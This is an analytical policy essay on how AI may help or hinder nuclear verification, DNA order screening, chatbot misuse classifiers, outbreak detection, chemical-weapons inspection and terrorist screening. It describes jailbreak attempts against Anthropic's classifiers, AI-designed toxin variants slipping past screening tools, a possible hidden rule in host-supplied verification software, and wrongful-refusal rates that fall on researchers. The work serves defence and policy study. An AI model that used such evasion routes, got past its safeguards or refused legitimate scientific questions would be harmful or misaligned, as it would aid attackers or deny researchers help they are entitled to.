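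A state could also try to hide a test. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting an explosion of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of conventional explosive. A smaller test could escape detection, as could a larger one in a big underground cavity, which muffles the vibrations. A state might even wait for an earthquake to mask the test. Carmichael and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied a detector that had a 97% chance of detecting a nearby buried explosion of 1.7 tons, but only a 37% chance when an earthquake's vibrations overlapped with the explosion's. That explosion was hundreds of times smaller than a one-kiloton test, but the study shows that a success rate from quiet conditions can be misleading. Hiding a test this way would be difficult, because nobody can predict the right earthquake and the explosives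 would have to be ready when it came.

### Smuggled material

Border posts and ports use large detectors that vehicles drive between. The detectors count gamma rays and neutrons, and sound an alarm if the count is unusually high. Bananas, cat litter, ceramic tiles and people who have recently had certain medical treatments can all set them off. If a port scans a million containers a year and 1% of them trigger harmless alarms, officers have 10,000 false alarms to deal with. If there were also one real smuggler that year, and the detector were certain to catch them, only one alarm in 10,001 would be real.

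Better software would help mainly by recognising harmless cargo. Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a detector that measures energy can often tell the potassium in fertiliser from uranium. Machine learning might do this faster, or with a weaker and noisier signal. Many published trials use simulated signals because researchers can't run repeated tests with plutonium in a busy port.

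Better identification of radiation sources can add little to detection, as an expensive American programme showed. Its new detectors measured the energy of gamma rays and used conventional software to identify their source. In 2009, the GAO reported on early tests comparing them with the older detectors. The new detectors were better at finding certain nuclear materials behind light shielding close to the level the government had specified. With slightly less or slightly more shielding, the difference largely disappeared, presumably because both kinds could detect the material behind less shielding and neither could behind more. The government later abandoned the programme.

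Shielding is the main obstacle to detecting highly enriched uranium. Its gamma rays are so weak that a few millimetres of lead stop nearly all of them, leaving little for software to analyse. Plutonium is easier to find because it also gives off neutrons, which lead hardly stops. X-ray images could reveal a suspicious block of lead, and AI is good at recognising shapes in such images.

Since 1993, states have reported more than 4,000 incidents of lost, stolen or otherwise uncontrolled radioactive material to the IAEA, and about 350 of them had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. In most of the publicly known cases involving material that could be used in a bomb, the police relied on informants and undercover buyers. A government trying to catch nuclear smugglers might therefore do better to spend its money on detectives than on data scientists.

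### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead. Otherwise a country could hand over decoys for dismantling and keep the real ones. But radiation measurements detailed enough to prove that a warhead is genuine could also reveal its design.

Inspectors have solved easier versions of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons without opening either one.

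Machine learning could extend this approach. The two sides might choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country wouldn't rely on fakes for its own defence. They would measure its radiation and train a program to recognise the pattern. The program would then check each warhead the host presented and display only "match" or "no match". It could learn to ignore small differences caused by age or position that might make an exact comparison fail.

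But anyone who obtained the trained program might be able to recover details of the design from it. And if the host supplied the program, the inspectors would have to worry that it contained a hidden rule, such as reporting a match whenever it detects a certain weak source of radiation.

A method that Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in 2014 avoids recording the secret at all. It sends neutrons through the object towards a set of detectors behind it. Let *x* be the number that a real warhead would let through to a particular detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with *N* − *x* counts. A real warhead then adds *x*, for a total of

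$$(N-x)+x=N$$

Every detector shows about *N*, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead. A fake that lets through *y* neutrons gives *N* + *y* − *x*, so the totals no longer match. To stop the host from preloading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the object being tested.

Philippe and colleagues (2016) built a working version that distinguished different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without machine learning. More recently, according to the *South China Morning Post*, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy combined the same general idea with a neural network, which they trained on simulated nuclear components. A plastic wall with 400 holes scrambles the radiation before the network analyses it. These trials show that the idea works on cubes and in simulations. No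 one appears to have published a test of a neural network on a real warhead, with another country's inspectors trying to catch a fake and the host trying to protect its secrets.

### The contest between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog argue that AI helps countries hide a nuclear weapons programme and helps others find it. A language model might replace scarce specialists in advising on how to arrange centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Computer simulations could replace some visible tests, and 3D printers could make parts that a country would otherwise have to buy abroad. AI can also search satellite images and shipping records for signs of a hidden programme.

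Some people expect AI to improve the hiding of nuclear programmes faster than their detection. Companies make their models better at science and engineering for commercial reasons, and a country seeking a bomb benefits without paying for the research. Inspectors depend on governments, which have tended to pay for better detection only after something went wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, inspectors discovered they had missed most of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and the IAEA then obtained wider inspection rights in countries that agreed to them.

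Allison and Herzog explore what might follow by giving hiding a score of 20 and finding a score of 50, then letting both grow for ten years. Hiding improves smoothly, at first doubling every 36, 25 or 7 months depending on the scenario, and levels off at 120. Finding improves in two small steps, or in three large ones if governments launch a big detection programme. They assume that someone tries to build a bomb in secret about once every 20 years. The table gives their results, along with the times when the two scores cross, calculated from their equations.

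| Hiding doubles every | Hiding overtakes finding after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With a big detection programme: hiding overtakes after | With the programme: undetected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | Not within ten years | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

The fastest scenario is the alarming one because even a big programme hardly helps. If more countries tried to get a bomb once hiding the attempt became easy, the expected number of undetected attempts there would rise to 1.44 without the programme, or 0.90 with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world governments would have to restrict the technology itself or give countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

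In the model, detection is nearly certain at the start. The chance of detection is still about 90% when finding leads hiding by 5 points, but only about 20% when hiding leads by 5. The risk is therefore roughly 4.5% for each year in which hiding leads, and the results depend almost entirely on when the invented curves for finding and hiding cross. Allison and Herzog reasonably present the model as a way to structure thinking rather than a forecast, but some of their conclusions don't follow even from the model. They say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but under their equations the risk would fall by only about 6%.

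The most important assumption is that hiding can score as high as 120. Allison and Herzog say this ceiling represents physical limits, such as the need for nuclear material, but it is more than twice the starting score for finding. If the ceiling were 50, hiding would never take the lead, however fast AI improved. Even with perfect AI advice on centrifuges, a country would still have to obtain uranium, build a plant and keep thousands of machines running, while trying to stop its own engineers from talking. Allison and Herzog report a similar objection from another scholar, Montgomery, that states often struggle to absorb new technology. They answer that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already know how to use it. That is true of the software, but knowing how to use it doesn't enable a country to build rotors that can spin at supersonic speed without breaking.

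Their argument is more convincing for the final stage, in which a country that already has the material turns it into a bomb. That work can take place in a small laboratory and depends more on knowledge. This strengthens the case for monitoring the material itself, since obtaining it may be the last step that inspectors have a good chance of detecting. Their complaint about slow institutions doesn't depend on the model.

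### When a state rejects the finding

Detecting a violation accomplishes little if nobody believes the finding. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Seismologists in several countries examined recordings of the event and placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. It was an earthquake, and the United States eventually accepted that it was not a nuclear test. Outsiders could correct the mistake because they had the same kind of data and understood the methods.

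Fujimoto and Benz say that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements like these, which trained experts can check for themselves against objective standards. They say AI systems are harder to verify because even specialists can't yet explain their inner workings to one another's satisfaction. The same difficulty would arise if a government used an AI system to accuse another country. Suppose a classifier gives a 97% chance that a tremor was a nuclear test. The accused government can reply that it doesn't know what data the developers used, how often the classifier is wrong in that region, or whether someone adjusted it to give that answer. An innocent government would raise the same objections, and they would be reasonable.

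Disputes of this kind already happen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. An AI system's verdict would be unlikely to settle such a dispute, and could make it worse if the accuser refused to show how the system worked.

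The accuser can avoid much of this trouble by using AI only to find the evidence. If a program detects fresh tracks outside a warhead store, an analyst can publish the two radar images and leave the program out of the accusation. Morić and Korda favour commercial satellites partly because a government can release their images without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Publishing the evidence works less well when it is a faint pattern across thousands of shipping records that no person would have noticed. Inspectors can still use the program to decide where to request a visit, and they would learn something even if the request were refused.

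Countries could also agree on an AI program in advance and test it together on known explosions and earthquakes, or on known bombers and decoys, which would make its results harder to dismiss. But a country with a copy could privately test decoys against it until one worked, so inspectors would also need some methods that they keep secret.

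## Preventing biological and chemical attacks

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of a scarce, radioactive material, which helps inspectors. But a virus can multiply from a tiny sample, and many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or medicines. Biological weapons have no inspectors, because the states that banned them in 1972 never set up a body to check compliance. Most proposals for using AI therefore focus on stopping attackers rather than finding stockpiles. Someone planning an attack may have to order DNA, and may ask a chatbot for help, so safeguards at either point could stop them. If those fail, doctors or chemical sensors might still detect the attack early enough to limit the number of victims.

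### Orders for synthetic DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, each usually written as a letter. A laboratory can send a supplier a sequence of these letters and receive the matching DNA by post, often within days. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary research, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers screen their orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any close match for review. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Several triplets can stand for the same amino acid, so two different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. The software therefore translates each order into a protein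 sequence and compares that too. Suppliers also check whether the customer's institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

Checking customers matters because attackers are so rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then have to clear about 10,000 harmless orders. If they could clear 99% of these using what they know about the customer, only about 100 would need a closer look. Checking customers wouldn't stop an attacker who works at a respected laboratory, though.

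Comparing sequences works only if a dangerous protein's sequence resembles one in the database. A protein's function depends largely on the shape it folds into, and different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. Biologists use AI design programs to find new chains for medicines and industrial enzymes. The same programs can rewrite a known toxin to make its sequence less recognisable while keeping roughly the same predicted shape.

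In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested how well screening detects AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants and submitted them to four commercial screening tools, which missed thousands. The researchers then worked with the makers to fix the tools, and GlobalSpec reports that the fixed tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

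That 97% is the share of computer-generated variants that screening caught, not the share of attacks it would stop. The variants were chosen because their predicted structures suggested that they might still work. Nobody made the proteins in this study, so some of the missed 3% might have been harmless. A later laboratory study with safe proteins suggests that today's design programs may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition while keeping its function. This is reassuring for now, but a better design program could make the 97% out of date even if the screening tools stayed the same.

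### Testing the repaired tools

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the repaired tools on short pieces of DNA, which contain less information than whole genes. They divided sequences for 5,505 dangerous proteins, mostly AI-made variants, and 1,036 harmless ones into about 870,000 pieces. A 2024 American framework asked suppliers to screen pieces of 200 letters or more, and recommended lowering the minimum to 50 letters by October 2026.

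Two of the four tools worked about as well on pieces of 50 letters as on whole genes. A third missed many dangerous sequences, while the fourth wrongly flagged many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better. To combine the two kinds of error into a single score, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

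*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of dangerous sequences that a tool flags and misses, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of harmless sequences that it flags and passes. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. At 50 letters, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. For comparison, a tool that caught 95% of the dangerous sequences in this test but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones would score about 0.66. (The harmless sequences were AI-made variants too, so ordinary orders would probably cause fewer false alarms.)

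The test started from variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole genes. It therefore measures whether the tools can still recognise a detectable gene from a short piece of it, not how many variants they miss altogether. Wittmann and colleagues also found that detection declined as the pieces became less similar to known dangerous sequences, as we would expect from software that looks for similarity.

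*Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a protein would do, whether or not it resembles known proteins. It recommends starting with toxins, because they are simpler than viruses, whose danger depends on many parts. According to Wittmann and colleagues, early versions of such software exist, but none is ready for suppliers to use. A short piece of DNA might also contain too little information for any software to predict its function. Suppliers would then have to consider the rest of the order, other orders and the customer's identity.

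### Questions to chatbots

An attacker with the right DNA would still have to know what to do with it, and might ask a large language model. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding ways around that training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore adds classifiers that check conversations as they happen.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two versions of classifiers that tell permitted requests from forbidden ones. To train them, the company first writes rules in ordinary English about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The company then uses the rules to generate example conversations for the classifiers to learn from.

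The newer version works in two stages. First, a small program called a probe checks numbers that Claude already computes while producing an answer, so it adds very little computation. If the probe detects something suspicious, a more accurate classifier examines the question and answer together. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers the second check.

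| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Result of attack tests | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | One high-risk weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38% more harmless questions refused | 0.05% of harmless questions refused |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the newer version, reports that this version needs one-fortieth of the computing of the researchers' own single-stage classifier. A company might be tempted to drop a safeguard that adds almost a quarter to its computing bill, but it could easily accept one that adds 1%.

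The attack results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Success rates also don't fully measure the danger, because an attacker needs only one method that works for every question. Testers found such a method against the first version, but had found none against the newer version after more than 1,700 hours. These are the company's own tests, although trying to break a safeguard is a more demanding test than measuring how often it recognises ordinary examples.

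### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a separate classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The main obstacle was that the agency couldn't tell a private company everything that makes a question about nuclear weapons dangerous, and the company couldn't hand over its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could legally use. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on invented conversations and sent the results to the agency to check.

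In these tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of dangerous conversations harmless.

The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. Overall, 96.2% of the labels were correct. If the only mistakes were missed weapons conversations, those conversations must have made up about 73% of the test:

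$$\frac{100\%-96.2\%}{100\%-94.8\%}\approx 0.73$$

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says the test used more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of wrongly flagging none of those 80. In real use, almost every conversation is harmless. If one in 100,000 concerned a nuclear weapon and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every true one.

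The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of real conversations. During a crisis in the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who didn't know that it was running. These results don't give an error rate for real use, but they suggest that the classifier works better for selecting conversations for a further check than as a reason to accuse anyone.

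### A laboratory trial with novices

Blocking these questions prevents attacks only if the answers would have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

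The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

AI seems to have helped more with the earlier steps. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished.

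The participants' records suggest why the AI's help was limited. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong when people asked which pieces of DNA to use, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

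The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, and at that lower rate a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to carry out the whole process.

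### What developers say about newer models

The trial used mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. In the company's own test, people who wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Opus 4, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, since someone can write a good plan without being able to carry it out.

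Developers remained cautious in early 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, a level for models that might meaningfully help novices create a known threat. Anthropic kept its stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not reached the next level, at which it could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but said this was becoming harder to rule out.

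These assessments rest mostly on written tests, planning exercises and expert opinion. The laboratory trial is good evidence that such tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, but it doesn't show that a newer model would help as little. Newer models make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that held the participants back, and people have had more practice using them. No one appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026. Until someone does, keeping the classifiers seems sensible, especially now that their drawbacks are so small.

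### Detecting an outbreak

If someone released a contagious virus anyway, the first sign might be an unusual illness or an unfamiliar genetic sequence in sewage. Sequencing machines can read fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so no one has to choose beforehand which virus to look for. Software then sorts the fragments by origin. It can look for a known pathogen, signs of engineering, or an unknown sequence that becomes more common from week to week.

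Viruses are hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mainly bacteria. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combined sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people had been infected. It estimated that in a week when 1% of the population caught covid (10,000 people in a city of a million), the virus would make up between 0.38 and 240 of every billion fragments, depending on the study. A laboratory that read a billion fragments might therefore find plenty of evidence of the virus or none.

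Selecting fragments that resemble respiratory viruses before sequencing reduced the estimated cost of detection by a factor of 24 to 29. But this helps much less with a virus unlike those the laboratory selects for, which is where reading everything should have had its advantage. Greater sensitivity does gain time. If infections double every three days, a system that needs only a tenth as many infections detects the outbreak about ten days earlier:

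$$3\times\log_2 10\approx 10\text{ days}$$

AI might help to recognise fragments that match nothing in the databases. METAGENE-1, a model that Liu and colleagues trained on genetic material from wastewater in 2025, scored about 0.93 on the Matthews coefficient when telling human pathogens from other sequences. That is a good result, but even a small error rate could produce many false alarms among a billion fragments. Waiting to see whether a sequence keeps becoming more common would remove many of them, though it would use up some of the time gained.

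Testing patients gives a stronger signal than testing sewage, if they go to hospital and a doctor orders the test. Benoit and colleagues (2024) examined seven years of sequencing at the University of California, San Francisco, covering 4,828 samples of fluid from around the brain and spine. The test detected 63.1% of infections, and 99.6% of patients without an infection tested negative. If a virus made people seriously ill within days, hospitals would probably notice it before a sewage laboratory did. Testing sewage would be more useful for a virus that spread for weeks before causing recognisable symptoms.

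### Tracing an engineered organism

A state might be less willing to attack with an engineered organism if it expected others to trace the organism back to it. Genetic engineers make many small choices, such as which standard parts to use and how to join them, and a program can learn the habits of different laboratories. The best-known test was a public competition that Crook and colleagues analysed in 2022. Teams trained programs on tens of thousands of plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use to carry genes, and then had to identify which laboratory had designed others, from about 1,300 possible answers. The best programs ranked the right laboratory first about four-fifths of the time and in their top ten about 95% of the time.

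This result is impressive, but it would be much less useful after an attack. The laboratories had deposited their designs in a public collection, which a secret weapons programme wouldn't do. An attacker could also copy another laboratory's habits to implicate it. Even a top ten that included the right laboratory would include nine innocent ones.

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, shows the limits of genetic evidence. The FBI compared mutations in the spores with samples from many laboratories and concluded that they came from a flask at an army research institute. It identified a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, as the attacker, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. A National Academies panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. An AI ranking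 of likely laboratories could help investigators decide where to start, but it would be weak grounds for an arrest and even weaker grounds for retaliating against another country.

### Vaccines and treatments

AI can help design molecules that stick to a virus. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that bind to influenza or the virus that causes covid. Doctors might use such proteins as treatments, and laboratories could use them to pull a virus out of a sample and make it easier to detect.

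In 2025, Swanson and colleagues had a group of language models work with a human researcher to design 92 small antibodies against covid variants. In laboratory tests, two showed improved binding to recent variants. Binding in a test tube is only the first requirement for a medicine, and most candidates that meet it never reach patients.

AI could help make vaccines available sooner by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping scientists to prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. Faster design would save little time by itself. Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until 18 December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time in between.

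Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a covid vaccine within 100 days of the virus's identification would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. They did not estimate how much of that speedup AI could provide. Faster vaccines would also help against natural epidemics, so money spent on them would do some good even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

### Chemical weapons

A nerve agent can kill within minutes, so there is no time to develop a treatment after a release. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tries to prevent states from having such weapons. Member states must declare certain chemicals and facilities, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a 15-member expert group, recommends starting by using AI to read the paperwork.

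About 90 states submit declarations, in six languages and ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the states don't use the standard format, and some send handwritten pages, so staff have to enter their information by hand. The proposed system would turn each document into text, translate it, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database. Inspectors could then notice, for instance, that one country reports exporting more of a chemical than its trading partner reports importing.

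The experts want a person to review every record and the system to preserve each declaration exactly as the state submitted it. If a 2,000-page declaration had 20 figures on each page and the software read 99.5% of them correctly, it would still introduce 200 errors, some of which might look like undeclared chemicals. Software that silently corrected "mistakes" could be worse, because it might remove an inconsistency that an inspector needed to see. The experts suggest starting with a small trial that draws on the IAEA's experience with similar software.

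AI could also help to identify unknown substances. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into electrically charged pieces and measures the pieces' masses relative to their charge. Chemists compare the resulting pattern with a library of known ones. A new nerve agent may not be in the library, but a program could supply the missing pattern by predicting it from the molecule's structure. In 2019, Wei and colleagues at Google tested such a program on ordinary chemicals and found the right molecule among the ten best matches in 91.8% of searches. That would help a chemist narrow down the possibilities, but accusing a government of using a nerve agent would require stronger evidence.

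False alarms are a severe problem for sensors meant to detect a chemical or biological release. A sensor that tests the air in a railway station once a minute makes about 526,000 tests a year. Even if only one test in 100,000 gave a false alarm, that sensor would give about five a year, and staff would soon stop trusting it. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would help, unless cleaning fluid or exhaust fumes set off both. The OPCW wants its partner laboratories to help find promising AI models and stresses that independent testers should verify claims about their performance.

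The same report suggests using AI to look for dangerous chemicals that the treaty doesn't list, and for ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients. The results would help inspectors, but they would also help attackers, as researchers found when they used drug-discovery software to look for toxic compounds. osint4cbrne's *Mind the Chemical Gap* criticises AI companies' safety tests for measuring biological risks in detail but mostly neglecting chemical weapons, and for not testing whether AI can help defenders detect them.

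Better software can't make a state obey the treaty. In November 2026, Britain told the organisation's members that Russia was the gravest threat to the ban, citing nerve-agent poisonings and the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* mentions AI only briefly, as an aid to verification and a possible source of new threats. A program that checks declarations won't find a chemical agent that a government has left out of them, unless another country's trade figures happen to reveal some of the ingredients.

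### Suppliers, downloadable models and blocked researchers

Screening protects only against people who buy from a supplier that screens. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen, and the consortium has estimated that they account for about 80% of the market. An attacker needs only one supplier from the rest. The quality of screening may also vary among suppliers that say they do it. In a 2023 experiment approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The pieces could not cause an infection by themselves.

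*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Governments may hesitate partly because a strict rule could put their own companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents free, automated software that would reduce this disadvantage and keep customers' orders confidential. It can also run on the small machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. Suppliers could not cite the price of the software as a reason not to screen, but those worried about losing customers to delays would probably still need a legal obligation.

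Classifiers have a similar limit. Anthropic can screen questions to Claude because it controls the computers Claude runs on. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, whoever runs it decides whether to use a classifier, and the developer can't recall the copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data may offer better protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the data they used to train models. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, hardly affected their general abilities, and made them resistant to extensive attempts to teach them the missing material. But the models could still use such information if someone included it in a question, so filtering wouldn't help against an attacker who already had the right documents.

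Researchers bear much of the burden of these safeguards. A wrongful-refusal rate of 0.05% means that one harmless question in 2,000 goes unanswered, but the rate can be much higher for questions about biology and chemistry, because most questions have nothing to do with either. If one harmless question in 200 came close to a forbidden subject and all the wrongful refusals fell on those, 10% of them would be refused. Many of the people asking them would be virologists, toxicologists or vaccine developers, who are also the people most likely to find a treatment.

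Exceptions for verified institutions would reduce this drawback, and some developers have begun to offer them. Like DNA suppliers, these developers would have to check that customers are who they claim to be. A scientist at a famous university could prove this in minutes, but it would be harder for one at a small laboratory in a poor country, where an outbreak might well begin.

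## Identifying terrorist suspects and targets

Screening DNA orders can stop only attackers who order DNA. Most terrorists have used guns, vehicles or home-made explosives, so police and intelligence services look for terrorists in records that nearly everyone leaves behind, such as airline bookings, bank transfers, phone calls and camera footage. Software compares these records with lists of known suspects, or scores people by how closely they resemble a known suspect. An analyst reviews the result, and someone decides on the response, which may be questioning at an airport, a travel ban, an arrest or an air strike.

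### From a booking to an arrest

Germany publishes unusually detailed figures on one such system. Airlines send passengers' booking data to a unit of the Federal Criminal Police Office. Software compares the data with police wanted lists, and with "patterns" meant to reveal suspicious journeys. Staff check every match before they forward it to the border police or customs. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, gives these results:

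| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 176.9 million |
| Cases from matches with lists | 242,427 |
| Cases from matches with patterns | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff forwarded after review | 100,406 |
| Arrests | 1,556 |

Staff discarded about 59% of the cases. Besides the arrests, officers carried out 5,408 open checks and 2,549 discreet ones, located 2,848 people and refused entry to 458.

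All the arrests followed from existing wanted notices, so the system found people the police were already looking for. The figures don't separate terrorism from other serious crime, or show whether any of the pattern matches led to anything. heise online's *BKA* reports 6,831 pattern cases in 2024, so the number fell by about a third in a year when passenger numbers rose by 15%.

### Starting from a suspect or from everyone

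In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) distinguish two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts from a known person and follows links to others. A pattern-based search examines a whole population for people who fit a statistical profile.

Their main example of a subject-based search is one that American agencies failed to carry out. In January 2000, surveillance of a terrorist meeting in Kuala Lumpur detected Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both flew to California. The CIA learned in March 2000 that al-Hazmi had flown there, but did not tell the FBI. The FBI began looking for the two men only in late August 2001, when it gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent with 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers also shared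 flats, postboxes, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so finding one could have led to several others.

A pattern-based search has to cope with a very low base rate. Suppose a program searches the records of 100 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning attacks. It flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an extraordinary achievement. That gives 990 true flags and about 100,000 false ones:

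$$\frac{0.99\times 1{,}000}{0.99\times 1{,}000+0.001\times 99{,}999{,}000}\approx 1\%$$

If checking each person took an investigator two weeks, the list would keep more than 4,000 investigators busy for a year. The estimate of 1,000 plotters may also be far too high. If there were only 50, about one flag in 2,000 would identify a real plotter.

Now suppose an informant reveals a training camp, and phone and travel records link it to 2,000 people, 20 of whom are planning attacks. The same program flags about 20 plotters and two other people, so 91% of its flags are right, because the lead has raised the base rate of plotters from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

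That is a little too optimistic, because a plotter's cousins and flatmates look more like plotters than the average person does. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless people in this group, it would produce about 99 false flags, and 17% of all flags would be right. Investigators could still check everyone on a list of 119 people. But this search can't find the other 980 plotters, because they have no link to the camp.

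### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Jonas and Harper think the population search would do much worse than in this example, because nobody could build such an accurate program. Companies learn to detect credit-card fraud from many thousands of known cases a year, but terrorist attacks are few and differ in how they are planned and carried out. Searching for unusual behaviour instead would not solve this, because most people do something unusual and terrorists could evade the search by acting as normally as possible.

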